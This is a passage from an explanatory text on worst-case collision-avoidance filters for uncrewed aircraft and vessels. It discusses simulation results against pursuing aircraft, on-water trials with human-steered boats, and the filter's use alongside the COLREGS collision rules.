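In long simulations, aircraft with this filter made up to twice as much progress towards their waypoints as aircraft with a distance-based barrier, at half the collision rate. Most safety measures in this field trade progress for fewer collisions, so an improvement in both is notable. But collisions still occurred, and the improvement is relative to another filter. The pursuers had a top speed of 0.75 kilometres per second, three times the 0.25 that the paper uses for the ego aircraft in a worked example. An aircraft slower than its pursuer lacks the escape option that the worst-case guarantee requires.

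These collision rates come from tests with pursuers, which are harsher than tests with most teammates would be, since a cooperative partner from another developer has no reason to chase anyone. Such a partner may cause fewer collisions, but tests with pursuers cannot measure how many.

Paine and colleagues ran on-water trials with three different uncrewed vessels and one steered by a person. They report that the worst-case filter coped with uncooperative behaviour from human operators.

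Paine and colleagues also compared the filter with behaviours based on COLREGS, the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, which require, for example, that two vessels meeting head-on pass each other on the port side. The rules specify manoeuvres for one other vessel at a time, so combining them in a crowded area can produce a poor compromise. They found that using the filter and the rules together gave the best safety and efficiency. The rules resolve most encounters early, so vessels seldom get close enough for the filter to act, and the filter still protects against a vessel that ignores the rules.
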